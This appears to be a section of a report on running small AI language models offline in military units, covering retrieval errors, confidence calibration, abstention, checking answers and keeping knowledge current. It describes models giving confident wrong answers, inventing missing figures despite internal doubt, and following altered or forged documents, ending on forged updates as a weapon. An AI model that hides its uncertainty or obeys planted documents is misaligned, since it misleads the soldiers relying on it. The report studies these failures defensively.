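Retrieval gives the model information it lacks. In an invented example, a company's mechanic asks the model for the torque of the rear wheel nuts on a six-wheeled truck. Before the unit left barracks, software split the unit's manuals into passages of about 300 tokens and stored an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

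The software now computes an embedding for the question and finds the five passages with the closest embeddings. A keyword search can run alongside, which helps with part numbers because two similar numbers may have nearly the same embeddings. The software pastes the five passages into the model's input, with their page numbers and an instruction to answer only from them. One passage gives the torque for the rear nuts as 450 newton-metres. The model replies "450 N·m, page 212", and the mechanic checks that page.

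A model's small store of facts matters much less when it can look up passages in documents stored on the device. This also takes little disk space or memory. A thousand pages of plain text take up about 3 MB of disk, though drawings need more, and five passages would need roughly 0.2 GB of working memory if the model used memory at the same rate as Qwen3-14B.

### How retrieval can still fail

If nobody loaded the truck's manual, the search still returns the five closest passages, which may describe another truck. The model can then give that truck's torque or guess from its training. The same problem occurs with a scanned page if the software never converted the image into text. Showing "no matching document" when no passage reaches a minimum similarity score would catch some of these cases.

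Even when the device has the right manual, the search may find the wrong passage. For example, the instructions for the front and rear axles could differ by only one word and one number. Splitting the manual into passages can also separate a table from its heading, such as "long-wheelbase version only", and then no model could tell from the passage alone that the figures don't apply to other versions. Storing the vehicle's name and the section heading with every passage makes such mistakes less likely.

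A model can also misread the right passage. If the table lists 450 N·m beside 332 lb·ft, and the model answers "332 N·m", the mechanic will tighten the nuts with about a quarter too little torque. Heavy quantization may increase such errors, since some 4-bit formats made models less accurate at searching long texts. Distillation may add other errors. Yao and colleagues describe reasoning models whose final answer doesn't match their working, although they observed this in questions without documents.

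Finally, the citation may not support the answer. The model might produce 500 N·m from its weights and cite page 212 because that page is about wheel nuts. A software check that the number appears on the cited page would catch the invented 500 but not the 332 with the wrong unit, so a person has to open the page to catch both errors.

Citing a source also doesn't make an answer more reliable than that source. The US Army's prototype VictorBot answers from posts that soldiers write on an internal forum and cites the threads it used, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Builds First AI Chatbot for Troops*. The Army's chief technology officer presents the citations as a way to reduce errors. A soldier can use them to trace the advice, but may find only that another soldier believed it.

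There is much less evidence on how often small models make these errors when given documents than when working from memory. FitzGerald and colleagues show an interface with links to the retrieved passages, but their military tests cover only recall. OpenAI states that looking things up tends to reduce hallucination but gives no figure. With tools, gpt-oss-20b's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 10.9% to 17.3%, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of searching and running code. Some systems let the model decide when to search, which adds another risk. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that an R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated more when using tools than an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size.

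The company could test its own system with 100 maintenance questions whose answers the mechanics know. Suppose the laptop holds the right manual for 95 of them, the search finds the right passage for 86 of those, and the model reads 80 of those passages correctly. The 80% score alone would not show that the 20 failures need different fixes. Five need a missing manual added, nine need a better search, and six need a model that reads more accurately. The mechanics should base the questions on their work rather than on the laptop's manuals, because otherwise the test won't reveal missing manuals.

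## Checking answers and declining to answer without outside help

In the invented maintenance test, the laptop got 80 of 100 questions right, and the mechanics could identify the 20 failures because they knew the correct answers. In the field they won't know the answers, and without a link they can't ask anyone at battalion. They need a way to tell, at the post, which answers they can use and which they should check or ignore.

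### Measuring calibration

A confidence score estimates the probability that an answer is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with a score of 80% are right. The company can test this with a reliability table. Software sorts the 100 answers into bands by score, then compares each band's average score with the share of its answers that were right.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Right | Gap |
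|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 10 | 60% | 4 (40%) | 20 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 55 (92%) | 3 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each band's gap by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) × |average scoreₖ − share rightₖ|

For these invented figures, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 3.3, or about 7 points. The model is overconfident in every band. But the lowest band has only ten answers, so the true share of correct answers there could easily be 20 points higher or lower. A real test needs several hundred questions.

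If the software gave every answer a score of 80%, the calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone find the 20 wrong answers. A measure called AUROC shows how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The bands in the table have an AUROC of about 0.75.

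Calibration error and AUROC can favor different confidence signals. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked a model with 2 billion parameters to name the food in photographs. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 1.1 points but an AUROC of 0.56. Its token probabilities had a larger calibration error, 5.3 points, but an AUROC of 0.95. The token probabilities were far better for deciding which answers to trust.

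### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, and software can average these over the answer to score it. A drone's detector produces a similar score for each vehicle it marks. But token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. If a model splits its probability between "450 N·m" and "450 newton-metres", the score falls even though both are right.

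Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler but usually less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% and adjusted it too little for harder tasks.

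The software can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that agree. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

If seven of ten answers give 450 N·m in various wordings, two give 500 and one gives 332, then *H* is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Neither method catches an error that the model repeats every time.

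A trained probe is a small formula that uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question, to estimate whether its answer is correct. Developers fit the formula to questions with known answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a probe can work better than asking the model how confident it is, because the activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, while the model's stated confidence follows an almost unrelated pattern.

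These methods differ greatly in how long they take. The table assumes that the company's laptop writes 10 tokens per second and that an answer has 60 tokens, so one answer takes 6 seconds.

| Method | Extra work per question | Extra time (invented laptop) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An average | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | About 5 tokens, or 300 with reasoning | 0.5 to 30 seconds |
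| Agreement among five answers | Four more answers | 24 seconds |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | Four more answers and up to ten comparisons of meaning | More than 24 seconds |
| Trained probe | One small calculation | Almost none |

Producing the repeated answers in parallel shortens the wait, as *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) points out, but only if the device has computing power to spare. Comparing the answers' meanings adds more time and computation. In *Trust in One Round* (2026), a checker of this kind took about six times the computation and five times as long as a single-pass score. The probe's extra computation comes before deployment, when developers have to run many questions repeatedly to learn how often the model gets each one right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ten runs per question worked almost as well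 as a hundred, and that one 20 GB graphics processor was enough for the training.

The extra passes can be worth the wait when the quick score is poor. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested two very small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, AUROC rose from 0.56 using the probability from one pass to 0.65 using agreement across the four orders. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The company could reasonably use token probabilities or a probe for every question and repeat answers only for the few questions with serious consequences.

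### Size, quantization and unfamiliar inputs

Larger models tend to have lower calibration errors, mainly because they get more answers right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 80% and 100% for every model and task, so the error shrinks as accuracy rises towards that level. In Ferdous's test, moving from a 2-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, both at 4 bits, raised the AUROC of token probabilities from 0.80 to 0.98, but that of stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69.

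Developers can lower inflated confidence scores with a correction fitted to test questions, but the right correction depends on the task. One common method divides the score's log-odds by a number called the temperature. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, *Provable Limits* reports a best temperature of 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A stated confidence of 95% would stay at about 95% on the science questions but fall to 58% on the misconception questions. A correction fitted to maintenance questions may therefore be wrong for medical ones.

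Quantization can harm a model's confidence scores more than its answers. Storing Ferdous's 2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits did better than either version, which supports using memory for more weights rather than more bits per weight. These results come from one family of models and 100 photographs, altered in various ways.

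In Khan and colleagues' smaller model, average confidence stayed at 68% while accuracy fell from 49% to 35% at 4 bits, so the calibration error rose from 18 points to 33. The larger model's error rose from 24 points to 28. Khan and colleagues used the simplest form of rounding on models much smaller than the company's, so their figures are probably pessimistic for the company's model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that 4-bit models were usually only slightly less confident on average, and *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization improved calibration in some vision-language models and worsened it in others. However, *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that averages can hide changes in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

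The damage may be repairable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites research in which developers recalibrated models after quantization. The company should at least build its reliability table from the exact model file on its laptop.

Even a table for the right file can mislead when the inputs change. Ferdous chose a confidence threshold at which each model answered 90% of clear photographs, then applied it to degraded ones. Under severe glare, the 2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits answered 65% of the photographs, and its wrong answers made up 12% of the whole set. The 7-billion-parameter model answered only 44% and made no errors. The threshold worked as it should for the larger model, although 44 correct answers are still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

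### When to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth *B*, a wrong one costs *C*, and declining to answer costs *D*. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and declining is worth −*D*. Answering is better when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > −*D*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*C* − *D*) / (*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 9, the threshold is 0.9 if declining costs nothing. If *D* = 4, it is 0.5.

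Losing reachback raises *D*, the loss from declining to answer. While the link works, the supply sergeant can send a doubtful fuel question to battalion and lose a few minutes. Without it, nobody else can answer, and the convoy may have to wait. Under the rule, the unit then accepts less reliable answers, although the model is no better than before. An answer at the new threshold of 0.5 loses 4 on average, which is acceptable only because declining also loses 4.

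The unit can often do better by changing how much it loses when the model answers wrongly or declines. A medic with a printed dose card loses almost nothing when the model declines, so *D* stays near zero with or without a network link. Checking answers lowers *C*. If the sergeant catches nine wrong answers in ten with little effort, *C* falls to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.47, even when *D* is zero.

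The rule also depends on calibration. With these values, an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.5 on average. If the model's score is 95% but such answers are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 3 on average. An overconfident model will therefore answer many questions it should decline.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have usually rewarded models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for declining.

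Kalai and colleagues trace the tendency to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Any model that writes statements can also judge whether a given statement is valid, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, apart from correction terms that are often small. The model can't judge well when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. Torque settings probably also lack a pattern the model could learn, so it would make similar errors on them.

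They propose telling the model in advance to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer and zero for declining. This is the answering rule above with *B* = 1 and *D* = 0, so a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model follows such instructions, its error rate should fall as *t* rises, and the company could test for that without asking for a confidence score.

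The incentive to guess is real, but the 2025 paper doesn't report an experiment in which different scoring made a model guess less. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that false answers aren't inevitable because a model can abstain.

Current models often fail to decline questions they can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for instance because a necessary fact was missing or the premise was false. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to how often the models abstained. A unit that switched from a small model to a frontier model would therefore not necessarily have seen much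 more abstention, though the tested models are now old.

Reasoning training made two models, one of them distilled from DeepSeek's R1, abstain 24% less on average than the models they came from. The trained models often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activations indicate when a problem has no solution, though the models fail to report it, so a probe reading those activations might catch some of these cases.

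The supply sergeant might leave out one vehicle's fuel consumption. A good model would respond with a request for it, while a poor one would fill in a plausible figure and use it to calculate a range. The company can test its own model by deleting a necessary figure from problems the model normally solves, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their questions. They found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more often but didn't solve the problem.

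### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention chooses the threshold from test data and puts a limit on the error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language models. The user collects *n* questions with known answers and gives each one a confidence score, such as the agreement among repeated answers. For any threshold, some number *k* of these questions would get a wrong answer instead of an abstention. The method picks the lowest threshold at which, there and at every higher one,

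(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the error rate that the user will accept. With 199 questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold satisfies the limit and the model must always decline.

The next question is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer if it comes from the same source as the other 199, because it is then equally likely to be any one of the 200. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a wrong answer to that question.

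The limit applies to all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers only half of them, up to 10% of the answers it gives could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of test questions, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

The proof doesn't apply when new questions come from a different source. Suppose the company sets its threshold with 199 questions about its own trucks, then captures vehicles of an unfamiliar type. If the model confuses the two types, it may give wrong answers with high scores, and the true error rate could rise from 5% to 20% with the same threshold. The procedure doesn't detect the change, because it never compares the new questions with the old ones. A threshold failed in this way on Ferdous's photographs, although he didn't use the conformal method.

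Changing the model file can invalidate the guarantee too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) kept errors below a 10% limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits by setting a separate threshold for each precision. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests methods that adjust during use by switching the questions from one quiz set to another. These methods rely on feedback about earlier answers, but a disconnected unit often won't find out which of its answers were right.

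### A second model

If two models each get 15% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%, of questions. But if the second model also fails on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%.

| Of 10,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 7,225 | 7,900 |
| One right, one wrong | 2,550 | 1,200 |
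| Both wrong | 225 | 900 |

When both models are wrong, the staff will still notice a problem if the answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. This figure is different from the invented 60% above, which is how often the second model fails when the first does.

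By their figure, the models would give the same wrong answer to 540 of the 900 questions they both get wrong. If the company accepted an answer only when the models agreed, it would accept 8,440 answers, of which 6.4% would be wrong. That is much lower than 15%, but 1,560 questions would go unanswered. If the models' errors were independent and their wrong choices random, only about 1% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

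Combining answers from several models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, whose errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

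Choosing a model from another developer may help a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The small-model study found no detectable difference in shared errors between pairs from the same family and other pairs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested models on reviewing work rather than answering questions. It reports that two reviews by one model overlapped in 52% of their findings, against 37–46% for reviews by different models, so different reviewers found somewhat more between them.

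The company's laptop has little room for a second model. One with 3 billion parameters at about 4.5 bits each would add 1.7 GB to the 11.25 GB file, not counting working memory. A checker that weak would also mark many right answers wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, the marks were too low for models more accurate than the one used for marking and too high for less accurate ones.

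### Rules, sources and people

Ordinary software is a better check where the task has fixed rules. For the fuel estimate, the language model can extract the figures from the sergeant's message and pass them to a calculator. Given 200 litres of fuel and 40 litres used per 100 kilometres, the calculator will always return a range of 500 kilometres. The form can block the calculation if a figure is missing, which prevents the model from inventing one. Similar rules can reject a grid reference with too few digits or a torque above the maximum for that bolt.

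These checks take milliseconds and aren't prone to the language model's typical errors, but they can't detect a plausible wrong input. If the model reads 40 litres as 30, the calculator will return 667 kilometres. The software should therefore show the extracted figures beside the original message. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme version of this approach, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. It would never hallucinate, though its database could contain mistakes. Such a system may be all the company needs for a short list of torque settings or radio frequencies.

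With retrieval, the software that looks for a number on the cited page can look for its unit too, so it could also catch the mechanic's "332 N·m". Checking whether a paragraph supports a sentence is harder and usually requires a second language model, which may make the same mistake as the first.

A trained person is probably the most independent check available. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three large models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Neither figure compares people with models, so they don't show how often a person misses a particular model's errors. If a mechanic missed three in ten of the model's errors, a 15% error rate would fall to 4.5%, half the rate left after the second model's check in the example.

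A sergeant can easily lose that independence if he sees "500 kilometres" first, because he may look for reasons to believe it. He should write down his own rough estimate before opening the model's answer. Before deployment, the company can mix known wrong answers into practice questions and count how many each person catches. This would measure the share of errors its staff notice, at least when they are rested and have time to look.

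## Keeping knowledge current over a weak link

An answer can pass every check in the command post and still be wrong because the facts have changed. Three dates determine how old its information may be: when the model's training data ends, when the documents on the laptop were last revised, and when the unit last exchanged updates with headquarters.

Each date can lead to a confident wrong answer, as in these three invented cases. In the first, the enemy starts using drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, and a soldier asks how to stop one. The model recommends jamming, because nearly all the drones in its training data were radio-controlled. In the second, brigade changes a radio procedure, but nobody revises the page in the document library. The company synchronises that morning and receives the old page again, which the model quotes accurately. In the third, a friendly platoon moves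 at 09:00 and headquarters records the move, but the company last synchronised at 07:00, so its laptop gives the old position.

A single "last updated" label would have hidden the problem with the radio procedure, because the page was old even though the synchronisation was recent. The software should show the page's date and the time of the last synchronisation beside each answer, and mark any answer that comes from the model's memory.

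### How old the model's own knowledge is

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but its knowledge of a subject can stop years earlier. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which versions each model predicted best. One model, RedPajama, best predicted versions from 2019, although its training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues found that new collections of web pages contain many old copies of articles, and that software for removing duplicates misses copies with small differences. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that knowledge can also run a few months past the stated date.

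*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the date at which their scores dropped. OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-20b, the base of EdgeRunner 20B, but the model's scores dropped at July 2023, and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Although it was instructed to write "I don't know" when it didn't have the answer, it declined only 28% of the questions about events after the drop. EdgeRunner AI's military training may have added newer facts, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the model better at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

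Pęzik and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more likely to invent recent events. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters declined to answer 13% of questions about events after its training cutoff, while the 27-billion-parameter version declined 46%. But Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters declined 81%, so training must matter as well as size.

Models are less accurate on recent facts than on older ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on medical recommendations that the authorities had reversed. On reversals from years before training, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 97% and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 100%. On recent reversals, they scored 61% and 64%. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 100% to 87%. The recent questions may also have been harder. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a similar drop in fact-checking,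 where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on material from before 2024 to 49% on newer material.

The confidence scores from the previous section are little help here. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six small models who held posts such as head of government or football coach. Semantic entropy and similar measures had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.57 at detecting facts that had changed since training, which is close to chance. A probe trained to detect them reached 0.83 to 0.95. A model's training data can't include later changes, so the probe may partly recognise the kinds of fact that change often. That could still help decide which questions need a document.

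Adding today's date to every question takes almost no effort and helps in some cases. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which open-weight models had stored both an old and a new fact but answered with the old one. Putting a date at the start of the question brought out the new fact in 61–81% of them. But a model can repeat a date without applying it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models a different current year. When asked directly, the models repeated the new year 94.6% of the time. When they had to continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will", their choice of tense followed the new year only 1.7% of the time.

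### How fast military knowledge ages

Advice on drones can be out of date within weeks, whereas the torque for a truck's wheel nuts stays valid for as long as the truck is in service. The drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimates that Russia and Ukraine develop new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, sometimes a few weeks. These are expert judgements rather than counts, but a study from the Australian Army Research Centre, based partly on interviews with Ukrainian practitioners, also describes accelerating cycles of adaptation.

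A model whose knowledge ended in July 2023 would be 39 months out of date in October 2026, which is 13 three-month cycles or about 85 two-week cycles.

A model with outdated knowledge could lack information about fibre-optic drones, which the Lowy Institute describes as impossible to jam and harder to detect. Its information would also need to cover how each side builds them. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), a Ukrainian technician explains that his side puts electronics in the hollow core of the cable spool, while the Russians fill it with explosives. A soldier who relied on a general description and picked up a captured spool could be killed.

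### The update budget

The invented company's link is connected for three hours a day and can carry at most 86.4 MB in that time. The table assumes a 10.6 GB model file, slightly smaller than the earlier estimate of 11.25 GB.

| Update | Size | Transmission time | With three hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 10.6 GB | About 15 days | About 123 days |
| Adapter or drone detector | 50 MB | 1 hour 44 minutes | Most of one day's link |
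| Text, nearly 700 pages | 2 MB | About 4 minutes | Same day |
| One corrected position | 200 bytes | 0.025 seconds | Same day |

A new model file would take longer to send over the link than Bendett's slowest cycle, so it should travel on a drive with the supply vehicles. All these times are optimistic because real radios use some of their capacity for error correction and repeated transmissions.

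The link may drop at any moment, so the most useful bytes should go first. One way to rank updates is

priority = *p* × *h* / *t*

where *p* is the chance that the unit will need the item before the next connection, *h* is the harm that the outdated version would do, and *t* is the transmission time. The adapter takes 250,000 times as long to send as the corrected position, so it would have to prevent 250,000 times as much expected harm to go first.

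Corrections to positions and radio procedures go first, along with notices that withdraw a document. Short notes on new threats come next, then longer documents, and finally adapters. A drone's detector is an exception because it can't use text and needs new weights to recognize a new type of vehicle or drone. Sending a 50 MB detector may be worth most of a day's link capacity if the unit is likely to meet the new type.

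Headquarters should split large files into numbered pieces, so that an interrupted transfer can resume and an urgent correction can go out between two pieces. A unit under radio silence can't ask for a missing piece, but it can see from the numbers that one is missing and wait for headquarters to repeat the broadcast.

### When a new document contradicts the weights

A text update works only if the model follows the new document instead of its training. Early studies disagreed about how often models do this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the document 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The first study swapped names in existing passages, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

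Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered figures and names in the documents used to answer 1,294 questions, including 249 about drug doses. When only the document was right, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters followed it 79% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. When only the model's own answer was right, Llama 3 followed the document 53% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Models followed the document more often when their own answer had a low probability, and less often when the document's figure was far from that answer. In one example, GPT-4o accepted a dose of 45 mg from an altered page but rejected 300 mg.

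That behaviour is sensible when the surprising figure is a misprint, but it could also lead the model to reject a surprising update that is true. For example, if a new enemy drone flies five times as far as the old one, the model may still give the old range.

In newer tests, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the current medical recommendation and told them to follow it. Even the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered 86 of 87 questions correctly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), however, reports that documents have the least effect on models' answers about facts that change often. Ahmed and colleagues' explicit instruction may account for some of the difference.

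But the same instruction makes an outdated document more dangerous. It raised the share of otherwise correct answers that an outdated recommendation overturned from 37% to 75% for the small Qwen model and from 30% to 66% for the small Llama. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem, as GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The company's software tells its model to answer only from the retrieved passages, so the model will probably rely on an old radio procedure as readily as a new one.

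Headquarters therefore has to withdraw the old page as well as send the new one. If both stay on the laptop, the search may return the old one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that sentences with a changed value scored slightly closer to the original on the usual measure of similarity than sentences that restated it. With both versions stored and no option to decline, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the old value 15–40% of the time. Yadav's software stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a new one arrives, which cut the rate to 0–3%. Each test used only 20 to 30 pairs of simple sentences. A real order would be harder to break into such facts because it has exceptions and cross-references.

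### Documents, adapters, edits and field training

A unit can also update the weights, either by receiving new ones or by changing them itself.

| Method | Sent to the unit | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document update | Up to a few megabytes | Facts that the model can look up | The search may miss the page |
| Adapter trained at the rear | About 50 MB | Terminology, report formats, habits | Works only with the model it was trained for |
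| Knowledge editing | Usually less than an adapter | One fact stored in the weights | May change some uses of the fact and not others |
| Fine-tuning in the field | Nothing | A detector that must recognise a new object | Leaves each unit with a different, untested model |

Text carries the same facts as an adapter in far fewer bytes, and the mechanic can read it. A 50 MB adapter holds about 25 million parameters at 16 bits each. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it could store about 6 MB of facts, though adapters may hold more or less than this.

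Knowledge editing changes a small set of weights to replace a stored fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried using it to change the year that models treat as current. Edits aimed at verb tense moved the year implied by the tense to within six years of the target, but hardly affected the year the models gave when asked directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on text with shifted dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. The current year is an unusually widespread fact, so a call sign may be easier to edit. Even so, a model could give the new call sign when asked for it and use the old one when drafting an order. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can also erase a small edit.

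The company's laptop can't fully fine-tune a language model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 320 GB for a 20-billion-parameter model, which is 20 times the laptop's memory. FitzGerald and colleagues used a cluster of machines and more than 40 full training runs to develop EdgeRunner 20B. They got the best results with batches of 1,024 to 1,536 packed records, and small batches disturbed the model's reasoning.

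Compact detectors are better candidates for the fine-tuning at the edge that Heininger describes. Latent AI, which sells software for this, claims that operators can retrain and redeploy its models "in minutes, not weeks", but gives no accuracy figures from before and after retraining. A detector retrained on 40 pictures of one new drone might learn to recognise the snow behind it rather than the drone itself, or get worse at recognising tanks.

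Sending pictures to the rear may be nearly as quick as training in the field. Transmitting a hundred cropped images of 50 KB each takes about ten minutes, and sending the new detector back takes an hour and three quarters. Staff there can also retest the detector before release and send every unit the same file. Field training makes most sense for a unit that expects to have no link for days.

### Units with different versions

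Suppose a brigade issues radio plan 12 at noon. Company A synchronises at 13:00, while company B last synchronised at 11:00 and then lost its link. Each company's laptop correctly reads the plan it has stored, but the plans differ, so the two companies listen on different frequencies.

Brigade could have plan 12 take effect the next morning, to give every company time to receive it. But a company cut off for three days will miss that deadline too, and a company under radio silence can't confirm receipt. The companies also need one frequency that ordinary updates never change, so they can compare plan numbers before they act together.

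Devices that share data directly can spread updates to units that headquarters can't reach, but they can also spread outdated information. Suppose company A receives plan 12 from brigade and then meets a vehicle that still carries plan 11. Software that treats the latest arrival as the newest version would replace plan 12 with plan 11. It should instead compare version numbers assigned by the issuer. For positions, each unit can number its own reports, so that its highest-numbered report always replaces the others.

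### Expiry dates

An expiry date on stored information helps protect a unit from relying on outdated facts when it never receives a correction. A position report might expire after an hour and advice on drones after two weeks, while a truck's torque figure needs no expiry date because it stays valid until someone changes the truck.

Small models handle expiry dates badly. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document with two different current dates, one before and one after its advice expired. The table shows how far the rate of old answers fell, in percentage points, from the earlier date to the later one. A perfect model would score 100.

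| Model | Dates only | Expiry given in a sentence | Expiry given in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 12 | 100 | 100 |

The company's model is closer in size to the two small ones. Ordinary software can compare two dates without error, so it should do this before the passage reaches the model. This works only if the dates are accurate. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a search that favoured newer documents. It reduced errors from outdated pages by 5 to 10 points when the dates were right, but could favour the outdated page when they were wrong.

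Hiding an expired page can make an answer less reliable if the model then relies on its weights, which are even older. When someone asks for a unit's position, the software could bypass the model and show the grid reference with "last reported 07:00, expired 08:00". After two days without a link, an expired report may be the best information the company has, and the staff can judge how far a platoon might have moved since.

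### Authenticating updates

Models follow documents so readily that a forged update would be an effective weapon. An enemy who could insert one false page might give the company the wrong radio frequency or put a minefield in the wrong place on its map.

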